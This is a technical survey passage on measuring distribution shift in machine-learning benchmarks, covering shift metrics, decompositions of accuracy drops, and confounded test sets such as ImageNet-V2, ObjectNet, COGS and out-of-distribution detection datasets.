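Their measure of covariate shift is the largest difference between training and test in how often two models disagree, which is the quantity D in the error bound discussed earlier. If the models can represent any function, it equals

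½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

This is the classifier ceiling on a different scale. If the ceiling is a, the covariate shift is 2a − 1.

They measure concept shift by how often the training and test labelling rules disagree. The measure has two values because this rate can differ between the training and test inputs. Suppose the rules disagree only on red squares, which the test rule labels as circles. If red squares make up 5% of the training images and 45% of the test images, the lower value is 0.05 and the higher is 0.45.

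The next table shows the measures for toy splits. Diversity and correlation shift are computed from colour, and the other measures from the whole image. The final row has no values for diversity and correlation shift because Ye and colleagues assume a fixed labelling rule.

| Change between training and test | Classifier ceiling | Diversity | Correlation | Covariate | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
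| None | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New colour | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reversed colour correlation | 90% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Red falls from 90% to 10%, independently of the label | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Red squares get the label "circle" | 50% | – | – | 0 | 0.25 |

The third row is a "concept split" only in the loose sense, so its concept shift is 0 by Zhang and colleagues' measure. The third and fourth rows have the same classifier ceiling and covariate shift, and differ only in the correlation measure.

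In real data the labelling rules are unknown, so Zhang and colleagues estimate them with one model trained on the training domains and another on the test domains. The resulting estimate of concept shift can be badly wrong. If both models relied on colour in the toy concept split, they would disagree about every image, and the estimated concept shift would be 1 instead of 0.

Something similar may have happened with real datasets:

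| Dataset | Covariate shift | Concept shift, lower value | Concept shift, higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.434 | 0.537 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.247 | 0.612 |
| VLCS | 0.256 | 0.303 | 0.523 |
| Office-Home | 0.238 | 0.353 | 0.505 |
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.152 | 0.192 |

The high value for PACS probably means that a model trained on some styles fails on others, which is the failure the benchmark is supposed to measure. If it instead reflected the labels, the labelling rules for different styles would have to disagree about half of the images in at least one part, but a dog is labelled "dog" in both a photograph and a sketch.

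The covariate figure for PACS, 0.325, also looks too low. If it were correct, no classifier could separate the styles with more than about 66% accuracy, yet Ye and colleagues estimated a diversity shift of 0.81 for the same dataset. The two teams divided the styles differently, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Zhang and colleagues use their measures to bound the test error of any model:

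test error ≤ training error + covariate shift + lower concept shift

test error ≥ higher concept shift − covariate shift − training error

They conclude that a good benchmark needs a large covariate shift and a small concept shift, since a large concept shift can make low test error impossible. For PACS, the second bound would imply that a model with no training errors gets at least 21% of the test images wrong, but ordinary models in Ye and colleagues' experiments got only 18.5% wrong on average. This is another reason to doubt that the estimates describe the labels themselves, though it isn't a direct contradiction, because those models started from a pretrained network and learned from three styles instead of two. NICO++'s low concept shift is still useful to know, because it means models trained on one set of surroundings transfer fairly well to another.

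### Dividing a drop in performance between P(X) and P(Y|X)

A large shift may do little harm and a small one may do a lot. Cai and colleagues therefore start from the drop in a particular model's performance and divide it into parts. The difficulty is that training and test labels can only be compared for inputs that occur in both parts. They define a shared distribution that is concentrated on such inputs:

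s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The designer can estimate the model's error on this distribution without new data by reusing the classifier that separates training items from test items. Assuming equal numbers of training and test items, the designer weights each training item by the classifier's probability that it came from the test part, and each test item by the probability that it came from the training part. Within each part, the items that could also have come from the other part therefore count most.

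Let e_train and e_test be the model's ordinary errors, and let s_train and s_test be its errors on the reweighted training and test items. Then

e_test − e_train = (s_train − e_train) + (s_test − s_train) + (e_test − s_test)

The first term is large if the shared inputs are harder than the typical training input. In the second, the mix of inputs stays the same and only the labels change from training to test, so it measures the effect of a change in P(Y|X). The third is large if the model does badly on inputs that are common in the test data but rare or absent in training. The first and third terms both come from a change in P(X), and Cai and colleagues say the division between them can be somewhat arbitrary.

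They tried this on the census experiments described at the start, whose causes they knew. When education was missing from the inputs, much of the drop between West Virginia and Maryland was attributed to P(Y|X). When the training data included nobody over 25, most of it was attributed to the third term. When older people were merely underrepresented, the first term was larger. Each result pointed to the remedy that raised accuracy in that case.

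The result depends on which features the calculation uses. In the toy concept split, a model that looks only at colour has an error of 10% in training and 90% in the test. The shared distribution contains equal numbers of red circles, red squares, green circles and green squares, so the model's error on it is 50% with either set of labels. The 80-point increase in error therefore divides into 40 + 0 + 40, all of it due to P(X).

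If we repeat the calculation with colour as the only feature, reweighting changes nothing, because red and green are equally common in both parts. The drop divides into 0 + 80 + 0, so all of it now comes from a change in P(Y|colour). Both answers are correct, but a reader who saw only one could draw the wrong conclusion about the split.

Cai and colleagues found a real example in satellite images when they compared ERM with DANN, a method that learns features whose distribution is hard to tell apart between training and test. Using each model's own learned features, they found that DANN lost less accuracy than ERM to changes in the distribution of features but more to changes in the relation between features and labels. DANN was no more accurate than ERM on the test images. The results of an audit based on a model's features therefore depend partly on the model.

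A more basic limitation is that the calculation requires training and test inputs to overlap. In the toy covariate split, the classifier perfectly separates red and green images from blue ones, so every weight is zero and the calculation is impossible. If only some of the test images were blue, the calculation would work, but the blue images would affect only the third term. If someone had mislabelled all of them, the calculation would attribute the resulting errors to P(X). The third term can therefore hide a change in P(Y|X), so a designer should check some of the labels by hand when that term is large.

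### Which part dominates in tabular data

Liu, Wang and colleagues applied this decomposition to five datasets from US census and traffic records in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). Their benchmark, WhyShift, mostly compares places, such as California and Puerto Rico. They attribute most of the drop in accuracy to shifts in P(Y|X) in 87.2% of the pairs where accuracy fell by more than eight points, although their introduction gives the figure as 80%.

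They also selected seven pairs for closer study. The last column shows how well a straight line predicts test accuracy from accuracy on the source data (R², where 1 is perfect), across 22 methods with 200 settings each.

| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to P(Y\|X) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi journey time, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
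| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older (simulated) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

In this small sample, accuracy on the source data predicted test accuracy well only where a shift in P(X) caused most of the drop in accuracy. If a split mainly changes P(Y|X), its designer can't assume that the best model on the source data will also be the best on the test data.

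Liu and colleagues suggest that missing features are the main reason for the pattern. An image usually contains most of what determines its label, whereas a row of census data leaves out much of what determines a person's income. Their explanation seems plausible, but the 87.2% describes only pairs with large drops. If changes in P(Y|X) tend to cause larger drops than changes in P(X), they will be overrepresented among such pairs, so the figure doesn't show how common they are among all shifts.

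*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the study, extends it to eight datasets and 172 pairs. Changes in P(Y|X) are still the most common kind of shift in its August 2025 revision.

Liu and colleagues followed up such a finding in the income task. They trained one model on each side of the split, weighted both towards the shared inputs, and used a shallow decision tree to find where their predictions differed most. For California and Puerto Rico, this was among college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. Adding 250 Puerto Rican records from this group to the training data improved accuracy more than adding 250 chosen at random.

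Many of these jobs depend on communication, so Liu and colleagues suspected that language played a part. The original survey recorded English proficiency, but the dataset left it out. Adding it cut the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. It made no significant difference between California and South Dakota, so which missing feature matters depends on the pair being compared.

### Single scores and unrecorded attributes

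*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single score can't, in general, summarise an audit. The paper studies detectors that score how unusual each item is. It proves that for any such score, if enough different items can share the same value, there are two different shifted distributions whose scores are distributed exactly like those of the training data.

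For example, suppose the score is the area of the shape. A test set of only circles and a test set of only squares could both have the same distribution of areas as the training set, so you couldn't use the score to detect either shift or tell the two apart.

The theorem doesn't rule out a well-chosen score that separates two particular shifts. But Jaziri and colleagues also tested existing detectors with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, as the training distribution. The detectors were good at separating these photographs from altered versions and from other datasets. Their scores were much less useful for identifying which alteration or dataset an item came from, because the scores for the different kinds overlapped heavily. Jaziri and colleagues' alternative adds noise to each item, uses a generative model to remove it, and measures similarity in several ways at different noise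 levels. The resulting list of numbers for each item made it possible to classify the type of shift as well as detect it.

Even a detailed audit can miss attributes that nobody recorded. If such an attribute is visible in the input, as a scanner's characteristic noise may be in an X-ray, the classifier in the third step can still detect it. The designer then has to work out which attribute it detected, perhaps by looking at the items it classifies most confidently. If the attribute isn't visible, like English proficiency in the census data, it appears only as a change in P(Y|X), and only among inputs that occur in both parts. If a hospital's scans look unlike any in the training data, there may be no shared inputs to compare, and the designer has to ask the hospital how it chose its patients and made its diagnoses.

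## Test sets that mixed several shifts by accident

A designer can run these checks before publishing a benchmark. For several well-known test sets, researchers looked closely only after publication and found a second difference between training and test data that could explain part of the reported drop in performance. Most of this work dates from 2019 to 2023, when models were much weaker, so the scores are outdated, but the same mistakes would still be easy to make today.

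### ImageNet-V2

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on it for almost a decade, and they may have tuned their models to its test images. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built ImageNet-V2, a new test set of 10,000 images (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They intended it to have no shift from the original test set, so they copied the original process. They took candidate images with similar upload dates to the originals from the photo site Flickr, and paid crowd workers to pick those that showed the right class.

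The models lost roughly 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy, and the best one fell from 83% to 72%. But their ranking hardly changed, and the models that scored highest on the old images tended to lose slightly less. If tuning to the old test images were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level.

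They had tried to make the new images as difficult as the old ones. For each image they estimated a *selection frequency*, the share of workers who agree that it shows its class, and then chose new images whose frequencies matched those of the old ones. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that this kind of matching fails when the estimates are noisy, even if they are right on average.

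Suppose workers select an easy image 90% of the time and a hard image 60% of the time. Suppose also that 80% of the old test images are easy, because the ImageNet team had already filtered them, but only 20% of the Flickr candidates are. Now take one image from each source that nine out of ten workers selected. The old image has a 97% chance of being easy and an expected selection frequency of 89%. The Flickr image has only a 71% chance of being easy and an expected frequency of 81%. Matching treats the two images as equivalent, but the Flickr image is more likely to be a hard one that happened to be selected unusually often.

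Engstrom and colleagues also give a formula for a simple case. Suppose the true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet and a Beta(α, β) distribution on Flickr. (Beta distributions describe quantities between 0 and 1.) After matching with n workers per image, the new test set has the distribution

n / (n + α + β) · p_ImageNet + (α + β) / (n + α + β) · p_Flickr

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the number Recht and colleagues used, 29% of this mixture still comes from the unfiltered Flickr distribution. With 40 workers, the share falls to 9%.

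To measure the real bias, Engstrom and colleagues showed old and new images together to 40 new workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the original measurements had put the new images slightly ahead, at 73% against 71%. The new workers were essential because the original measurements had already been used to choose which images to keep, and that choice favored images that had scored high by chance.

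The new experiment also used better-paid and more carefully screened workers, which could have affected the comparison. Engstrom and colleagues therefore repeated the matching on the original data with fewer workers per image. With five workers instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise was causing the gap.

They then estimated how large the gap would be if both sets of images had the same true selection frequencies:

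| Correction | Average accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 |
| Reweight the new images using the 40-worker readings | 5.7 |
| Also estimate the remaining bias by leaving out one worker at a time | 4.6 |
| Model the true selection frequencies directly | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

About 30% of the gap remains in the last row. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that part of this remainder is also bias, because some workers are stricter than others and the old images have passed two rounds of screening by different groups of workers. The rest could be some other shift or overfitting to the old test images. The correction also weakens one of the arguments against overfitting. Before the correction, each point gained on the old images went with a gain of 1.13 points on the new ones. Afterwards the figure was 1.01 ± 0.09, so gains were no longer clearly larger on the new images.

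ImageNet-V2 therefore contains a covariate shift towards harder images. This might also contribute to the correlation shift that Ye and colleagues estimated for it, since features predict labels less reliably in harder images. The models did make more mistakes, but most of the drop in accuracy isn't evidence that they fail on new images of the same difficulty.

### ObjectNet

Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet in 2019 to test classifiers on unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Crowd workers used an app to photograph everyday objects at home, producing 50,000 images in 313 categories. On the 113 categories that overlap with ImageNet, ImageNet classifiers scored about 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet itself.

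Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, also noticed that ImageNet photographs often show a single object close up, while ObjectNet photographs seem to show more objects. The classifiers receive the whole picture but score a point only for naming the labelled object. A model that answers "keyboard" when given a photograph of a banana on a cluttered desk may have recognised the keyboard correctly, but its answer is marked wrong.

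Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images from the overlapping categories, then ran six models on the boxes and on the whole images. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%.

Borji's scores on whole images were lower than the published ones, and the reason is unclear because the original code wasn't available. Scores on the boxes were only about 10 to 15 points higher than the published scores. Borji estimates that even a 30-point improvement on the published scores would leave a gap of at least 15 points, and agrees with Barbu and colleagues that ObjectNet is much harder than ImageNet.

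Cropping to the boxes removes clutter, but it also makes the object larger in the model's input and cuts away much of the background, which ObjectNet varied on purpose. Some of the recovered accuracy may therefore come from reducing the intended shift. The comparison also lacks a control, since the ImageNet scores come from uncropped images and might rise with cropping too. A cleaner test would compare uncropped ObjectNet images that show one object with those that show several. Borji hadn't counted the objects in either dataset, so the claim that ObjectNet is more cluttered is only an impression.

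While drawing the boxes, Borji also found wrong labels, objects that people can hardly recognise, and categories that are easy to confuse, such as bath towels and dishrags. People scored about 95% in a pilot study by Barbu and colleagues, but that doesn't show these problems are minor, because they were naming the objects present in the scene, and clutter doesn't hurt someone who can list several objects. It would be fairer to ask people for a single label, as the models have to give.

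A follow-up, *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), provides bounding boxes for 5,875 ObjectNet images in 29 categories. These categories also appear in COCO, a dataset for training models to locate and name objects. Such models are better suited to cluttered scenes. However, only one object per image has a box, so a tester has to avoid penalising a model for finding the others.

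### Spurious-Motif

The second difference in Spurious-Motif was deliberate, but it still makes the results hard to interpret. *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced Spurious-Motif, a dataset of 18,000 graphs, along with the DIR method. As in GOOD-Motif, each graph joins a base to a motif, and only the motif determines the label.

In training, each graph combines a motif with its matching base with probability b, and with each of the other two bases with probability (1 − b)/2. The test set pairs motifs and bases at random, which removes this spurious correlation. Wu and colleagues also included larger bases in the test set to make the shift more severe, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the correlation.

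To separate these two possible causes of failure, Gui and colleagues tested the shifts one at a time in GOOD-Motif. The table shows accuracy, where guessing would score about 33%:

| Shift between training and test | ERM, no shift in the test | ERM, shifted test | DIR, shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base correlated with label in training only | 92.0% | 81.4% | 72.1% |
| New types of base | 92.6% | 68.7% | 61.5% |
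| Size correlated with label in training only | 91.7% | 70.8% | 56.3% |
| Larger graphs | 92.3% | 51.7% | 50.4% |

On GOOD-Motif, ERM lost 11 points when only the base correlation changed and 41 points when only the graphs got larger. Size could therefore account for much of a model's failure on Spurious-Motif. We can't tell how much from these figures, because the size difference in GOOD-Motif is very large and Spurious-Motif has its own range of sizes.

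DIR did worse than ERM on all four shifts, although Wu and colleagues had reported that it outperformed existing methods on synthetic and real data. Separating the shifts may not explain the difference, since Gui and colleagues also used a different dataset and training set-up. Still, their results make it risky to treat a good score on Spurious-Motif as evidence that a method can ignore a misleading base.

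Researchers still use the older dataset. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) says that the spurious correlation disappears in the test set, and warns that models that overfit to the bases may lose accuracy. That explanation is reliable only if the training and test bases are the same size. *ProtoGDA* (2026) builds two variants with 3,000 graphs each, one that pairs particular motifs with particular bases and one that pairs them uniformly. Comparing the two would isolate the correlation as long as both use bases of the same size, which is easy to check by counting nodes.

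### COGS and ReCOGS

COGS, which Kim and Linzen released in 2020, tests whether a model can work out the meaning of new combinations of familiar words and phrases. The model translates an English sentence into a *logical form*, a formula that represents its meaning. For "Emma saw a dog", the formula is

`see.agent(x_1, Emma) AND see.theme(x_1, x_3) AND dog(x_3)`

Here `x_1` is the act of seeing and `x_3` is the dog. The numbers are the positions of the words "saw" and "dog", counting from zero.

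Models scored close to 100% on new sentences of the same kind as those in training, but almost always 0% on some of the harder shifts. In one of these, phrases such as "the cake on the table" appear only as objects in training ("Emma ate the cake on the table") and as subjects in the test ("The cake on the table burned"). In two others, the test sentences have more levels of nesting than those in training, as in "Noah knew that Emma said that John saw that the cat painted". These results looked like strong evidence that the models couldn't combine meanings.

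Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) suspected in *ReCOGS* that the format of the answers affected scores on COGS. COGS marks an answer as correct only if it matches the expected formula exactly, including the variable numbers, even though `dog(x_3)` and `dog(x_7)` mean the same thing if the variable is renumbered throughout the formula. To find out which details mattered, they trained two small networks from scratch: an LSTM, which reads a sentence one word at a time, and a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

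The formulas in COGS had a redundant "x_" in front of every number. This made `x` the most common symbol after a comma, with 44,846 occurrences in training, compared with 4,279 for the most common name, Emma. Some COGS tests require the model to put a name in that position. When Wu and colleagues deleted the "x_", which didn't change what the formulas meant, the Transformer's score rose from 62% to 81% on one of these tests and from 74% to 92% on another.

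The nesting tests had a different problem. More deeply nested sentences are also longer, so they need variable numbers that never occur in training, and a network can't learn what to do with a number it has never seen. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples into longer ones, which introduced the higher numbers without deeper nesting. Both networks then far surpassed the best published scores on these tests, which had been 25% and 35%, so the earlier failures came mostly from length.

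For the test with modified subjects, the numbers in training had always been fairly high, because objects come late in an English sentence. Wu and colleagues tried several additions to the training data:

| Addition to the training data | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Some sentences with the object moved to the front | 8.1% | 18.6% |
| The same, plus filler words ("um") | 8.7% | 20.5% |
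| Phrases such as "a leaf painting the spaceship", with a new symbol | 54.9% | 24.7% |
| The same phrases, with the symbol already used for "on the table" | 88.7% | 82.7% |

The last two rows show the largest gains, but they change more than the format. "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" has a modified subject, which the original training data lacked. The formula in the last row also uses the same symbol as the test. The rows with moved objects are better evidence about word position, and their gains are much smaller.

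Wu and colleagues also question whether the original test was fair by Geiger and colleagues' definition. A learner that sees modifiers only on objects could reasonably conclude that subjects can't have them, since real languages treat subjects and objects differently in many ways.

The revised benchmark, ReCOGS, removes the "x_", adds longer training examples, and includes some moved objects and filler words. It also replaces the position numbers with random ones and accepts any consistent renaming of the variables. On the test with modified subjects, scores rose from zero to 13.4% for the LSTM and 4.5% for the Transformer, so both models still fail on most examples.

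ReCOGS introduced some of this difficulty by removing the position numbers. Both networks did considerably better on a version that kept them, so this incidental detail had also been making parts of COGS easier.

A correction can also remove something the test should measure. Qiu and colleagues (2022) had removed the variables altogether, and models scored much higher. But Wu and colleagues point out that the new formula for "A zebra needs to walk" could also mean that one zebra needs a different zebra to walk. The format no longer tested whether a model keeps track of which mentions refer to the same individual, so part of the improvement came from an easier task.

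### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some test sets measure whether a system can detect images that belong to none of its training classes. A *detector* scores each image, usually using a trained classifier, and flags low-scoring images as unfamiliar. The standard baseline score is the *maximum softmax probability* (MSP), the probability the classifier assigns to its most likely class.

The intended shift here is a change of class, but early tests often changed the style of the images too. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, give the example of a model trained on CIFAR-10, whose small photographs show animals and vehicles, and tested on SVHN, which shows house numbers. A detector could succeed by noticing either the new classes or the new style. To separate the two, they used blurred or noisy versions of CIFAR-10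 to change only the style, and the similar photographs of CIFAR-100 to change mainly the classes. (They call new classes "concept shift", which adds another meaning to that overloaded term.)

#### Familiar objects in the test images

When ImageNet became the usual training set, a new problem appeared. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets of "unfamiliar" images and found that many showed objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes:

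| Test set | Images with a familiar object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB, easy version | 53.4% |
| SSB, hard version | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole class overlapped with one in ImageNet. Places includes hayfields, for example, and ImageNet has a class for hay. In other cases, an object from an ImageNet class appeared incidentally, such as a plane in a picture of the sky.

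These images lower the scores of good detectors. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar images and rejects every unfamiliar one would accept about 95% of the 57% of Species images that show something familiar. Its measured error rate would be about 54%, even though it never accepted an unfamiliar image. A weaker model that failed to recognise the familiar objects would get a better score.

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared MSP with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. Removing the familiar images from Species lowered the error rate of MSP by 25.6 points and that of Mahalanobis distance by 33.2. On Places, the rates fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. Contamination had therefore hidden about 7 points of the difference between the two methods on each dataset.

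Their replacement, NINCO, has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they checked every image by hand. With one strong pretrained model, most methods that use the model's internal features clearly beat MSP. Across all the models they tried, only a variant of Mahalanobis distance and methods based on cosine similarity did so fairly consistently. The best detector still accepted as in-distribution 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which resemble ImageNet's sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which it tended to confuse with bagels.

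#### Changes in style

NINCO removes familiar objects but takes its images from several other sources, so their style may differ from ImageNet's. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to hold the style fixed by choosing 637 new classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from. The same process had therefore produced both sets of images. They excluded classes that overlap with familiar ones, such as frozen desserts (which include ice cream), and classes that people can't reliably tell apart from familiar ones, such as violas, which look like violins.

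The next table compares nine detectors on OpenImage-O, which comes from a different source, and on ImageNet-OOD. The score is the percentage chance that a detector rates a random ImageNet image as more familiar than a random image from the test set, so guessing scores 50. Each figure is an average over 13 classifiers.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 |
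| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| Max-Logit | 87.9 | 80.5 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 |
| MSP (baseline) | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 |

ASH-B beat the MSP baseline by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but fell slightly behind it on ImageNet-OOD, where no method beat the baseline by even one point. Max-Logit's small advantage came from giving higher scores to ImageNet images that the classifier had got wrong, not from spotting new classes, which it ranked almost the same as MSP did.

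The table alone doesn't show that style was responsible, because the new classes in ImageNet-OOD might be closer to the familiar ones. Yang and colleagues found more direct evidence by comparing ImageNet-OOD with ImageNet-R, which shows familiar classes in drawings, sculptures and other renditions. Even among images at a similar visual distance from ImageNet, several newer detectors flagged the renditions more readily than the new classes. When they zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier was still 98% confident of the right answer, but ViM's score for the image fell from above 99% of the ImageNet-OOD scores to above only 62% of them.

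They also ran the detectors on networks with random, untrained weights. Such a network has learned no classes, so the detectors should have no basis for scoring one image as more familiar than another. They still scored blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as especially familiar. On ImageNet-OOD they stayed close to guessing, as they should. This control takes little extra work to add to any detection test. If an untrained network can separate the two sets of images, a detector can pass the test without recognising new classes.

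#### Which correction to trust

The two corrected test sets lead to different conclusions about some methods. Mahalanobis distance gave the best single result on NINCO but scored 15 points below the baseline on ImageNet-OOD. The choice of classifier probably explains much of the difference. The NINCO result came from a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance often did worse with other models. Yang and colleagues used only convolutional networks trained on the 1,000 classes.

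NINCO and ImageNet-OOD may each have the weakness that the other avoids. Yang and colleagues warn that NINCO could contain hidden changes in style. Bitterwolf and colleagues found familiar objects in 20% to 53% of the images in five earlier test sets drawn from ImageNet-21K, and argue that someone has to check every image. Yang and colleagues spent 20 hours choosing classes for ImageNet-OOD by looking at samples, and six hours on a final review. If one person viewed all 31,807 images in those six hours, they spent about 0.7 seconds on each, so the review could have missed some familiar objects in the background.

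Both sets are still in use, and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes each as manually checked. A method that beats the baseline on both with the same classifier is more convincing than one that beats it on only one.

### Recurring causes and their signs

These cases suggest some signs that a tester can look for before knowing what went wrong:

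| Cause | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| A new collection process | Cluttered scenes in ObjectNet | Accuracy recovers when the tester removes something that wasn't part of the intended shift |
| A changed format | Variable numbers in COGS | Every model scores close to zero, and rewriting the answers without changing their meaning raises the scores |
| Correlated attributes | Larger test graphs in Spurious-Motif, new image styles in detection tests | A model that can't use the intended difference, such as an untrained network or one that sees only graph size, can still tell the two sets apart |
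| Selection on difficulty | Noisy matching in ImageNet-V2 | All models lose a similar amount and keep their ranking, and new measurements of difficulty disagree with those used for selection |
| Items that don't belong | Familiar objects in Places and Species | Stronger models make more "errors", and people who look at those errors side with the model |

None of these signs is conclusive. A score of zero for every model may also mean that the training data don't determine the right rule, and a genuine shift can lower every model's accuracy by a similar amount. Each sign is a reason to run a controlled comparison that changes only the suspected cause.

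Selection on difficulty can also be deliberate. ImageNet-O contains images chosen because a particular classifier confidently assigned them to a familiar class. This makes the test hard for that classifier and similar ones, so comparing them with different models may be unfair. The selection also tends to pick up images that really do show a familiar class, so a test set built this way needs an especially careful check by hand.

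Such a check can be useful even if it covers only a random sample of the test set. With 400 random images, as in the survey by Bitterwolf and colleagues, the standard error of the estimated share of bad items is at most 2.5 percentage points. If the tester finds none, the true share is probably below 0.75% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The models' most confident errors are also worth inspecting, because mislabelled and misplaced items tend to be more common there. For the same reason, the share of bad items among those errors will overstate the share in the whole test set.

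## Comparing methods across single and combined shifts

Two methods can rank differently on the same well-isolated test depending on how the tester tunes and scores them. This is easy to see in GOOD, where Gui and colleagues published scores for each method on covariate, concept and no-shift splits, with two kinds of validation data.

### The reference score

Researchers usually measure the harm done by a shift by subtracting a model's OOD score from its ID score. For ERM on the HIV concept split by size, the loss is 24.8 points (88.05 − 63.26). (The score is the percentage chance that the model ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one.) Measured from ERM's no-shift score of 80.86, the loss is only 17.6 points. The other 7.2 points come mostly from the spurious correlation, which still holds in the ID data and raises ERM's score there.

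Gui and colleagues attribute the lower no-shift scores to more varied training data, but the results for DIR suggest this isn't the main explanation. DIR, which looks for the causal part of a graph, scored 79.19 on the concept split's ID test set and 79.40 with no shift. If the varied data were much harder to learn from, DIR should have scored lower with no shift too. The no-shift training set is also 71% larger, which should have helped ERM, so the correlation may have raised ERM's score by even more than 7.2 points.

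The ID score can also be too low a reference:

| Task and domain feature | ID, concept split | No shift | OOD, concept split | Loss from ID | Loss from no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV molecules, size | 88.1 | 80.9 | 63.3 | 24.8 | 17.6 |
| Coloured digits, colour | 90.0 | 77.3 | 42.9 | 47.1 | 34.4 |
| Sentences, length | 94.4 | 91.6 | 72.4 | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| Motif, base | 92.0 | 92.1 | 81.4 | 10.6 | 10.7 |
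| PCBA molecules, scaffold | 26.0 | 33.8 | 21.6 | 4.3 | 12.1 |

PCBA is a collection of 128 laboratory tests on molecules. Its no-shift training set is 65% larger than its concept training set, which could explain why the no-shift score is higher. A reader who saw only the ID and OOD scores would think the concept split did little harm.

The gap from the ID score measures how much a particular model's performance will drop when the correlation breaks, while the gap from the no-shift score measures how much performance it lost by learning from correlated data, as long as the training sets are the same size. A designer who wants the second number should train another model on a balanced set cut down to the size of the correlated one.

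Neither gap is a good way to rank methods, because a method can have a small gap by doing badly everywhere. DIR's gap on the HIV task is 18.2 points smaller than ERM's, but about half of that comes from DIR's lower ID score. The same caution applies to *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), which compared a model built from smooth curves with LightGBM, a popular tree-based model. On test regions cut out of 40 tabular datasets, the smooth model's performance dropped less between ID and OOD data (p = 0.006). This is evidence that the smooth model extrapolates more gracefully, but not that it is the better model to use. A model that falls from 82 to 76 has a smaller drop than one that falls from 90 to 80, but scores lower in both conditions.

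### Which validation data to use

As mentioned earlier, ERM's OOD score of 63.26 falls to 44.75 when ID validation replaces OOD validation. The choice changes the ranking of methods as well:

| Method | OOD test score, ID validation | OOD test score, OOD validation |
|---|---|---|
| DIR | 68.3 | 72.6 |
| Deep Coral | 47.6 | 62.3 |
| Mixup | 46.2 | 64.9 |
| GroupDRO | 45.4 | 61.4 |
| ERM | 44.8 | 63.3 |
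| VREx | 44.4 | 60.2 |
| IRM | 44.2 | 59.9 |
| DANN | 43.3 | 65.3 |

DANN is last in one column and second in the other. The standard deviations between runs are mostly 2 to 4 points, so the order below DIR is uncertain. But DIR clearly beats ERM in both columns, by 24 points in one and 9 in the other.

The ID validation set contains the same correlation between size and activity as the training set, so selecting a model on it favours whichever version has learned that correlation best. The version of ERM chosen with OOD validation had a lower ID score, 82.97, which suggests it relied less on size.

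The choice of validation data mattered much less in the covariate split by size, where ERM scored 58.41 with ID validation and 59.94 with OOD validation. OOD validation can even make results worse. When the task was to predict the solubility of molecules with new scaffolds, switching from ID to OOD validation raised ERM's OOD test error from 0.183 to 0.200. The scaffolds in the OOD validation set differ from those in the test set, so a model that suits one may not suit the other.

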